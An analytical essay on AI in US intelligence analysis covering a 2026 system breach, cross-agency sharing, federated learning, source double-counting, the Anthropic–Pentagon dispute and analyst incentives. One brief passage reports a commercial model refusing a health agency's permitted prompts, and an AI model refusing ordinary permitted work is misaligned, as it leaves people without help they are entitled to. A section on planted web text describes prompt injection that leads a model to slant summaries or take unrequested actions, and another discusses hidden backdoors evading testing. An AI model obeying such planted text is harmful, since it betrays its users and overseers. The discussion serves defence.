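In November 2026 the New York Times broke the news that hackers had broken into a system for analysing open sources, affecting the CIA, ODNI and NGA. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). One person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach to DiMolfetta (2026) for *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, and a second said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The Associated Press reported in *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026) that it was unclear who the hackers were or what information they had compromised.

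Some of the people who spoke to the Times believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026, originally to help organisations defend themselves. Two of these people said early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China. The tool alone is weak evidence, because it has been public since July and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world.

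Public information can still be worth stealing from an intelligence agency. The Straits Times points out that commercial data can be highly revealing when combined with other data. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Starks (2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who says analysts' searches would show an adversary America's intelligence priorities and blind spots. He also says these systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet. There is no public evidence that the hackers obtained any searches.

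A chatbot probably makes this danger worse. A search for "fuel convoys border" reveals a topic, but a prompt such as "What would we see in the capital if the president feared a coup?" reveals a hypothesis. Agencies need to keep such prompts so that others can check the answers, and the archive becomes a target. Each prompt may be harmless on its own, but 500 from the same office could deserve classification by compilation. Agencies could at least move old prompts off internet-facing machines.

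### Whether agencies can share answers without sharing files

Some people hope that AI will let agencies share what they know without sharing their files. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) described an early version, in which analysts and AI agents would work together across controlled-access networks "efficiently and securely". The AI would also detect when two analysts were pursuing related matters and tell them to talk to each other. In a more ambitious version, an AI reads each agency's files where they are, and outsiders get only its answers. For that to work, the AI must have access to the files, its answers must reveal less than the files would, readers must be able to use the answers without seeing the files, and the files' owners must agree.

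Access is partly a technical problem. If each agency runs its own AI, the agencies can exchange questions and answers without moving their files. But the agency that receives a question learns what the other one is working on. The AI can read only what somebody has put into the system. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, a British review, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) report the concern that AI platforms will favour structured data over human reporting and observation.

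A single answer usually reveals less than a file, but many answers together may reveal as much. Suppose a secret source works in a ministry with 1,000 employees. Ten yes-or-no questions could identify the source if each one halves the number of candidates. A question such as "Was the source at the meeting on 4 March?" looks like a sensible check on credibility. Limiting each user to five questions would not help much, because two colleagues could combine their answers.

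The claim is weakest on whether readers can use an answer without the files. If the NSA's AI reports that an invasion is unlikely, the State Department analyst can't tell whether this rests on ten good intercepts or one officer's joke. An answer based on Curveball's false reports could have been a clear "yes". Blanchard and Taddeo cite interviews in which analysts worried about losing the background that colleagues normally pass on in conversation. The analysts also feared that others would misread their early notes on a report, and an AI could do this by treating the note "invasion?" as a finding.

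The answer could include the number of separate sources, their dates, the level of confidence and the name of someone to call. Each addition makes the answer more useful but also reveals a little more.

The owners may be more willing to share answers than files, because an answer can omit details about the source. But some analysts in those interviews withheld information to protect their own identity as well as a source's, and a platform that records who contributed what would not reassure them.

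The claim therefore holds for narrow questions, such as whether an agency has anything on a certain name or whether any of its reports contradict a draft. An analyst asking "Will they invade?" needs to read the files or talk to someone who has.

The alerts that the National Academies imagined are more promising because they lead to such a conversation. They might also have helped in early 2000, when the NSA could have identified Nawaf al Hazmi but nobody asked it to. An alert doesn't need a request, although it reveals to each analyst that the other is interested. People must also act on the alert. Blanchard and Taddeo mention a federal agency whose investigators rarely followed up the leads an AI gave them, because they had too little time and preferred their own leads.

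### Federated learning and cross-domain transfer

Federated learning lets agencies train one model together without pooling their files. Each agency trains a copy on its own files and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back an updated model. The agencies repeat this until the model stops improving.

Suppose one agency has 30,000 photographs of tanks and another has 10,000. Training raises one of the model's weights by 0.4 at the larger agency and lowers it by 0.2 at the smaller one. The coordinator multiplies each change by that agency's share of the photographs and adds the results, so the shared weight rises by (0.75 × 0.4) − (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.25.

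The photographs never leave their owners, and a thief who breaks into one agency can't steal them all. But researchers have reconstructed training images and text from such changes. Encryption can hide each agency's changes from the coordinator, which then sees only the total. With just two agencies, each can still work out the other's change by subtracting its own contribution from the total. For the smaller agency, the calculation is (0.25 + 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. With ten agencies, each would learn only the combined change of the other nine. Adding random noise gives more protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

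A model trained through federated learning may still reveal what it learned from any of the agencies. Under Directive 505, its output could then carry the strictest markings found in any of their files. Federated learning is therefore better suited to a model that counts tanks than to a chatbot.

Cross-domain transfer moves files between networks with different levels of secrecy, through equipment that checks them. Moving a news article up to a Secret network is easier than moving a report down from one. On the way up, the equipment can restrict data to one direction so that no secrets flow back, and the main risk is that something harmful arrives with the article. On the way down, software checks the report's markings, searches for forbidden words and removes hidden data such as earlier drafts, and a person may review the result.

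These checks are good at stopping a Top Secret paragraph left in by accident, but worse at detecting what a text implies. "An aide who attended the meeting on 4 March" contains no forbidden word, but it endangers the source if only three aides attended. AI makes word lists less useful because it can express the same secret in many ways. It can also write shareable versions faster than people can review them. Another AI could check for what a hostile reader might infer, but it would need access to the facts being protected, so it would have to run on the more secret network.

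ODNI and the Defense Department are working to share classified commercial cloud services, according to Defense One. Agencies on the same cloud may need fewer copies of each other's files, but they still have to move reports between classification levels.

### How one source comes back as three

AI summaries can make a single report look like several. Suppose the State Department analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The CIA then circulates a report from someone inside the foreign ministry who says the leader has decided to invade. The analyst thinks such a report is three times as likely if an invasion is coming as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. She multiplies the odds by 3 and gets 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

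An AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency summarises the report in a daily digest, and another at the Treasury uses it in a paper on fuel prices. The analyst's AI retrieves all three documents and tells her that three agencies have reported a decision to invade. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies by 3 once for each document.

| Times she counts the report | Odds of invasion | Probability |
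|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Once (correct) | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Twice | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three times | 27 to 4 | 87% |

On the American scale, her judgement has gone from "unlikely" to "very likely" because of one person's word. The same error can also make her estimate too low. If the source had said there would be no invasion, with a likelihood ratio of one third, her estimate should fall to about 8%. Counting him three times would take it below 1%, and she might stop watching the border.

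A second document can still add evidence. If the Defense Intelligence Agency had checked the claim against its own sources and found modest support, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds would be 4.5 to 4, or a probability of 53%.

People mistook repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation long before AI, as they did with Curveball. AI summaries make this mistake easier because they change the wording that would have revealed a copy, and they may drop the phrase "according to a single source". Another AI may then summarise those summaries the next day.

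The remedy is provenance, a record of where each claim came from. The CIA could give the source a code number, and every AI could include it in its summary. The analyst would see the same number three times and count the report once. But code numbers bring back the problem of joined facts. A hundred reports with the same number might show that one person sees fuel contracts, cabinet minutes and the leader's diary, and there may be only one such person. It would be safer if the analyst could send the three documents to the CIA's system and get back only a count of the separate sources.

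### Planted text

A hostile government can plant material in the public sources that agencies' AI systems read. This might be a false story, or text meant to influence the AI directly. A language model receives the analyst's request and the retrieved page together as text, so it can mistake something on the page for an instruction. The model might then slant its summary or, if it has tools, take an action that nobody asked for.

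Agencies can limit the damage from planted web pages by splitting tasks between AI systems. An AI that reads the open web should not also have both access to secret files and a way to send messages out. Another system can pass on its summaries, marked as unverified. This doesn't stop false claims, but it makes it harder for someone to use a planted page to get secrets out.

If three agencies share a collection of web pages, one planted page can affect all three and produce summaries that agree. Someone who breaks into a shared system might also be able to add or change pages, though there is no public sign that this happened in the November breach.

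An agency can remove a planted page the same way it removes a withdrawn report, but answers that drew on the page will still be in circulation. The agency has to find those answers and warn everyone who received them, which it can do only if its systems recorded the sources behind each answer.

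## What agencies and AI companies tell each other

An agency can delete a planted page from its own index, but it can't easily repair a model that somebody else built. Agencies get many of their models from companies, so the supplier is in effect another organisation in the human-AI team. Analysts depend on the supplier's work, and the supplier could use what it learns from them to improve its next model, but it often learns very little.

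An agency can't see how a company trained its model, including which texts and recordings it used, what behaviour it rewarded and which weaknesses it found but did not fix. Companies guard these details from competitors, and even they can't predict every answer a model will give. The company can't see the secret tasks on which its model fails. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of one such relationship. Anthropic supplies American national security agencies with special versions of its Claude models, called Claude Gov. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the scores. It also can't alter a model or shut it down once the customer has installed it.

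### A dialect that the model misreads

Suppose the fuel truck drivers in the border case speak a regional dialect in which a short word means "not yet". The company trained its model mostly on speech from the capital, where a similar word means "now". When a driver says that the fuel has not yet reached the depot, the transcript shows that it has. An NSA linguist replays the call, notices the mistake and finds it again in 15 of 30 calls from the same district.

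She can't send the company the recording, which is Top Secret and belongs to a compartment. Even a description of the error would tell the company, and anyone who has hacked it, that the NSA listens to people from that district. Whoever approves her report has to decide how much to leave out:

| What the agency sends | What the company can do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Speech recognition is sometimes poor" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
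| A list of ten dialects, including the real one | Test all ten and collect more recordings | An interest in at least one of the ten |
| The dialect and the two words | Reproduce the error and correct it | The district |
| The recording | Look for the exact cause | The call, and perhaps how the NSA got it |

The list of ten regions is probably the best choice, because the company can test its model on local radio from all ten without learning which one matters to the agency. This costs more than testing a single dialect, and the agency may have to pay for it.

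The NSA can respond to the error the same day by sending calls from that district to a linguist. The contractor that built the analysts' software can add a note about the two words to the model's instructions, but this won't help if the speech program's transcript already contains the wrong word. A lasting repair usually has to come from the AI company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before anyone uses it, so the linguist may be checking those calls for months.

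Reporting a failure is much easier when the work isn't secret. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A refusal is also easier to notice than a wrong "now" in a transcript, which looks like any other word.

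### What Memorandum 11 asks of suppliers and agencies

Memorandum 11 devotes much more space to control over AI systems than to information sharing. Its full text, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), covers any AI system that staff depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary is able to prevent the system's use, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House summary shortens this to a rule that nobody can disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval. The full text is looser about small changes, but stricter in that it covers what a company is able to do as well as what it is allowed to do.

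Agencies may meet the requirement through contract clauses "or other means". A clause can forbid a company from switching off a model, but the company can still do so if the model runs on the company's computers. An agency that runs its own copy on a classified network is much better protected.

The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must notify two of the president's assistants of each one within 30 days. Agencies were supposed to change their purchasing rules by early October so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

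The memorandum does not require suppliers to explain how they trained a model, or agencies to report failures. The NSA would therefore break no rule if it never told the company about the dialect.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy advocacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum removed the Biden administration's framework of restrictions and safeguards without replacing it. EPIC argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens" when the law protects some noncitizens too.

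EPIC is right about the wording, but a memorandum can't take away legal rights, and this one tells agencies to follow the law. The missing framework matters more for suppliers. If a company must allow every lawful use of its model, the only limits are the law and the government's rules. The government has not published the policy that should contain many of those rules.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

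American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had begun asking Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

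Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a public statement on 26 February (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But he wrote that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He said of the Pentagon's demand, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", but offered to help it move to another supplier if it wished.

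The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and said the company wanted a veto over military operations. He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

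The government's case rested partly on its inability to see inside Anthropic's model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the military would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might alter it during an operation. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to models once they were installed, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it.

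Testing a model reduces that risk but can't remove it, whoever supplies the model. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a hidden behaviour, a test with 5,000 random prompts has about a 61% chance of missing it.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier creates an operational risk, whatever its intentions, if it can withhold a critical technology, alter it or set conditions on its use. This is a stronger argument for the government than one that depends on sabotage. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for Hegseth's further order, which barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

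The dispute may also discourage suppliers from asking how agencies use their models. Michael held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive wanted to know, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Suppliers aren't entitled to the details of a live operation, but if the government treats such questions as hostile, they will ask fewer of them, including useful ones about where their models fail.

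The phase-out affected intelligence work mainly through the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, NGA and Defense Intelligence Agency. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean article that cites the BBC, reports that Claude had sorted and analysed information in the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, about two months later than planned because so many systems contained Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic", and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week.

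Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was nevertheless using Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, while the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was still calling the company a risk. In June the administration imposed export controls on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency might still have earlier versions. The government lifted the restrictions after several weeks (CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

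The lost access seems to have mattered mostly for finding software weaknesses, and there is no public sign that it delayed or damaged any assessment. But Anthropic disabled the models barely a week after Trump signed Memorandum 11. The memorandum's clause would not have prevented this, because it protects agencies from companies and adversaries but not from the government's own orders. A British or Australian service that relies on an American model could lose it in the same way.

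The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and blocked the government-wide ban. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

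Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

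Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts for now. The surviving designation appears not to cover the CIA or the State Department, which are outside the Pentagon, and Lin's ruling means the ban no longer binds them. Neither has to use Claude, and it isn't public whether they do.

### Whether several suppliers make an agency safer

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael thinks the Pentagon would have been wrong to rely on a single model even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. An agency that moves from one supplier to three cuts its chance of losing all its AI that year from 10% to 0.1%, but its chance of losing at least one supplier rises to 27%. Most agencies should prefer having three,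 since losing one model of three is a nuisance and losing the only one could stop the work. Having three suppliers protects the agency less if all their models reach analysts through the same contractor's software, because the agency could then lose them together.

Analysts who have a replacement ready may still not know when to rely on it. Suppose that out of 100 intercepted messages, 20 are in the dialect, 20 others mention dates and 60 are ordinary. The old model correctly translates half of the dialect messages and 95% of everything else. The new model has no trouble with the dialect but mistranslates half of the messages that mention dates. It also translates 95% of the rest correctly. A linguist, who makes no mistakes, has time for 20 messages.

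| What the analyst does | Right with the old model | Right with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every translation | 86 | 86 |
| Sends the dialect messages to the linguist | 96 | 87 |
| Sends the messages with dates to the linguist | 87 | 96 |

When the model changes, an analyst who has learned to distrust the old model's dialect translations loses nearly all the benefit of that knowledge. Until she recalibrates her trust, she will rely on her experience with the old model and refer the wrong messages to the linguist. The agency might overlook this and consider the models interchangeable because they are equally accurate on average.

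The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the obvious real case, but the public evidence on it is poor. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in the move looking successful, and users' preferences and a model's speed don't show whether its answers are right. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, so changing supplier might not help.

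More suppliers also mean more communication. The NSA would have to tell three companies about the dialect, so the information could leak from any of the three. If each company replaces its model three times a year, analysts have nine changes to learn instead of three. An agency could reduce these problems by giving a second supplier a tenth of the routine work all year, so that some analysts already know that model's weaknesses when they need to use it.

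### Joint testing and cleared staff

Under the arrangements the court described, Anthropic took no part in the Pentagon's tests of its models. Testers gave each model prompts resembling real work and compared its behaviour with established baselines and human responses. The company only responded to feedback and requests. This keeps the supplier from influencing the results, but a tester who finds that a model fails on a dialect may not know why. In a joint test, an engineer who knows which recordings the model was trained on could listen to the failures and suggest a cause.

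Memorandum 11 encourages some joint work by allowing partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The partnerships are mainly meant to protect American models from theft and copying, so the partners would have to choose to test dialects as well. The memorandum also gave officials until early October to submit standard test methods for review. Some of these may be classified, in which case a supplier without cleared staff could fail a test without ever seeing its contents.

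Clearing a company and its staff takes time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, and its employees still need personal clearances. A cleared engineer may be able to listen to the intercepted call, but she can't describe it to the uncleared colleagues who will train the next model. She can ask them to collect more speech from ten regions, but the agency could have made that request without her. She is more useful when the cause of the problem is unclear, because she can test several explanations on the real recordings and take only a general instruction back to the company.

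### Telling analysts that a model has changed

Under Memorandum 11, a company can't make a material change to a model without the government's approval, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the analysts about the change. Directive 505 has rules on notice between agencies, but an analyst can still miss a change inside her own agency, because she may see only a new version number or no visible difference at all.

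It is also unclear what counts as a material change. A contractor can keep the same model but rewrite its standing instructions, for example to keep summaries under 200 words. The summaries may then omit the phrase "according to a single source".

Public documents don't seem to describe how agencies announce such changes to their analysts. A good notice would be short and specific. In the example with the dates, it would tell analysts that the new model handles the border dialect well but gets half of the messages with dates wrong, so all messages with dates should go to the linguist from Monday. The agency can write this only if it has run both models on the same messages before the switch. It should also keep the old model available for a few weeks, so that an analyst whose estimate suddenly changes can check whether the new model or events at the border caused the change.

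## How working conditions and incentives affect collaboration with AI

A linguist who finds that a model misreads a dialect has to decide whether to report it. Writing the report might take her three hours and save fifty colleagues half an hour each. The agency saves 22 hours overall, but she falls three hours behind on her own work, and her managers may never learn who found the error. Agencies face a similar mismatch when they decide whether to share secrets. How reporting an error affects an individual analyst depends on what her managers record and reward, and on how much time they give her.

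### What the tools record about analysts

An AI system that learns from an analyst's searches has to record them. The adaptive triage system in the border case ranks new intercepts by what the analyst has already opened, so it keeps a list of those items and perhaps how long she spent on each. A security officer could use the same list to find a leaker, or a manager could use it to compare her with other analysts.

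American agencies recorded analysts' work long before they had language models. In the 2000s, a government research programme used software called the Glass Box to capture what analysts did at their workstations during a live intelligence mission. Hampson and Cowley explain that developers had previously relied on analysts' own accounts of how they worked. By 2006, according to *Glass Box* (2006), the system had collected over 100 gigabytes of data from eight staff years of work, and researchers regularly received copies to help them build better tools. There was good reason to record the work directly, since professionals' reports of how much they rely on a system may not match their decisions, as Hood found with AI recommendations.

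The main public study of how analysts see AI tools is *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021). It draws on interviews with analysts and received funding from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre in North Carolina where analysts and engineers from the NSA and other agencies develop tools together. Some analysts said in the interviews that they kept information off shared platforms to protect a source's identity or their own. The interviews can show what worries analysts, but not how common those worries are.

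Vogel and colleagues also discuss accountability, drawing on research showing that bias can enter a computer system through its design or its data. An analyst may therefore have to answer for a fault that existed before she used the system. Another concern for Vogel and colleagues is software that takes over part of a manager's job, such as assigning work or rating workers. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues note in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that researchers have observed this mainly in the gig economy, but that it is spreading to ordinary workplaces. An intelligence agency could start managing analysts this way without intending to. Triage software already chooses what an analyst reads, and if it also reports how fast she gets through the list, her manager can use that to rate her performance.

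Vogel and colleagues use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy to judge when this kind of recording is acceptable. She distinguishes privacy from secrecy and argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. For example, a patient expects her doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to her employer. In her account, whether a flow is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

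The idea suits intelligence work because analysts can't reasonably expect to go unwatched. Government computers warn users that the owner may monitor them, and people with clearances accept checks that most employees would refuse. What they can object to is a record made for one purpose reaching someone who wants it for another. For the log of one analyst's searches, the answers might look like this:

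| Who receives the log | Purpose | Does it fit what the analyst has accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| The triage software | Ranking tomorrow's intercepts | Yes, if she knows that it learns from her |
| A security officer | Looking for bulk downloads | Yes, this comes with the clearance |
| Engineers at another agency | Building a new tool | Only if somebody told her |
| Her manager | Rating her work | Not unless the agency announced it beforehand |
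| Reviewers under a later director | Looking for bias in her questions | No |

Under Nissenbaum's test, a new flow of information that breaks the old norms can still be right if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A manager could argue that the log would identify analysts who never open a report that contradicts them, which is worth knowing.

People behave differently when their manager will see a log of what they open and ask. An analyst might open certain reports to look diligent, and avoid asking the AI whether the president fears a coup because the question would look like a waste of time. The manager then learns less from the log than he thinks, and the triage system learns from behaviour that was partly for show. If the software also treats each click as a recommendation to colleagues, the whole office could end up reading the same few reports.

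Some evidence for this comes from an experiment at a Chinese mobile phone factory, described in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), which Vogel and colleagues cite. Production lines did better when a curtain hid them from managers, partly because workers felt free to use improvements they had been hiding. In other experiments, employees felt that monitoring by AI invaded their privacy more than monitoring by human managers did. Analysts may be more used to being watched than either group, or may have more to hide from someone who reads their work unsympathetically.

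Little research addresses analysts directly. Vogel (2021), in *Big Data, AI, Platforms, and the Future of the U.S. Intelligence Workforce*, called the lack of scholarly attention "striking" given how much the agencies produce. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that agencies need to consider the human factors before they design and deploy AI. For example, an agency can easily decide before launch that the triage system's logs will store no names. That decision is harder after a year of storing them, because somebody will have found a use for the records.

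Developers can also learn how analysts work without recording everything they do. In *Tech Trajectories*, Reid, Kampe and Vogel interviewed analysts during the development of a digital tool called Journaling. A new tool disrupts analysts' writing routines, which helps them describe habits they normally don't notice. The interviewer never needs to see a secret text. Interviewing is slower than logging and yields far less data, but analysts decide what to share.

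### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

Finished assessments usually go out in an agency's name, so readers may not know who wrote them, but managers do. AI makes authorship harder to judge even within the agency. A label saying that AI "substantially influenced" a product doesn't show a promotion board whether the analyst spent two days correcting the draft or ten minutes reading it. If the board counts products, it favours analysts who spend less time checking drafts, because they can finish more of them.

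The log of prompts and edits would settle the question, but analysts have reason to resist sharing it with the board. One option is to let an analyst choose two or three assessments she is proud of and submit only those records, with the AI's first draft beside the final text.

Blame influences whether an analyst overrules the AI. Suppose she disagrees with its answer, and p is the probability that she is right and the AI is wrong. She gets 2 units of blame if she accepts a wrong answer, since everyone else accepted it too, and 5 if she wrongly overrules the AI. Her expected blame is 2p for accepting and 5(1 − p) for overruling, so she is better off overruling only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

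The team gains from her overruling the AI whenever p is above 50%. Between 50% and 71%, she protects herself by letting through an answer that she believes is probably wrong. Other ways of sharing out the blame move the threshold:

| Blame for accepting a wrong answer | Blame for wrongly overruling a right one | She overrules if her chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 71% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
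| 5 | 2 | 29% |

The last row shows what might happen if an agency harshly punished anyone who "just believed the machine". Analysts would reject answers that are probably right.

Nobody outside the agencies knows which row is closest to the truth, but research on doctors suggests it is the first. In an experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. An analyst who overrules a correct AI leaves similar evidence in the system's logs.

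Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, volunteers did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, caught more of the events that the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. In a related 1998 study, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Analysts are probably more like the pilots, so requiring another sign-off may add little.

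Accuracy and information sharing can also depend on whether people are held accountable for their results or their reasoning. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for one, the other or both for ten months. Forecasters accountable for results became more accurate than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. Combining the two gave some of each benefit. Intelligence agencies tend to judge analysts' reasoning, through the tradecraft standards, because the results of an assessment may take years to appear.

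None of these accountability experiments involved a language model, which can supply a reason for whatever it recommends. This could weaken the effect of accountability, because an analyst who must justify her reasoning to a supervisor can get a convincing justification for a wrong answer from the system that produced it.

### When an agency retracts old assessments

Analysts can also be blamed years later by people who were not in charge when they did the work. On 20 February 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered that 19 of the agency's past reports be retracted or substantially revised. According to CIA (2026), they did not meet tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had chosen them from hundreds of reports from the past decade. Deputy director Michael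 Ellis, who later announced the AI coworkers, led an internal review that reached the same conclusion.

The agency published three of the reports with parts blacked out. They cover women who recruit for violent white extremist movements (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020).

Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) quotes him saying he had sent such reports back for years, "observing that they contain no intelligence". His complaint differs from the CIA's, because an assessment can be free of bias and still not be worth a secret agency's time. Reasonable people could hold that view of the contraception report.

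Critics defended both the reports and the people who wrote them. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read all three reports for The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* and found clear judgments, cited evidence and no policy recommendations. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected mainly to who had judged the reports. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), he says that intelligence professionals, not political appointees, should decide whether analysis is sound.

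Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argues that events have confirmed the report on extremism, which described women taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 an American court sentenced Dallas Humber to 30 years in prison for crimes connected with the Terrorgram Collective, a terrorist group for which she had produced propaganda and recruited members. One case can't confirm a trend, and the choice of subject can be biased even if the report is accurate. But the CIA accused the reports of breaking professional standards, and in its announcement it didn't identify a sentence in any of them that did, while the public has no way to judge the other 16 reports.

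O'Neill expects analysts to learn from this which judgements bring punishment, and therefore to hedge and avoid awkward subjects. The announcement mentions no discipline for the authors, and nobody has published a measurement of this effect. But analysts have other reasons to be nervous. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed two senior officials after an assessment reportedly contradicted the administration's account of a Venezuelan gang. Three months later, according to Lawfare, she publicly revoked 37 security clearances.

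AI makes later review a greater concern for analysts because it leaves more of their work to judge. The reviewers of a 2015 report had little more than the finished text and its sources. A reviewer in 2036 could have every prompt behind a report written today, including the hypotheses the analyst tried and dropped. An AI could also read every product from the decade, instead of the hundreds that the board read. Analysts who think about this may stop using AI to test unpopular hypotheses, although that is one of its best uses.

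The planned AI coworkers will compare drafts with the standards. If an agency's leaders wrote their own idea of bias into the software's instructions, it would affect every draft before any colleague saw it. But if the instructions were published, the software could also protect analysts. It would apply the same test to everyone, and an analyst whose report had passed could cite that result if a later director disagreed with the report.

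### When platforms reward speed

Most pressure on analysts comes from lack of time. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read. Over time, he thinks, this makes it harder for analysts to seek deeper understanding or to hold back when the evidence doesn't support a judgement. Managers may not notice, because nobody intends this effect and it rarely causes an immediate error.

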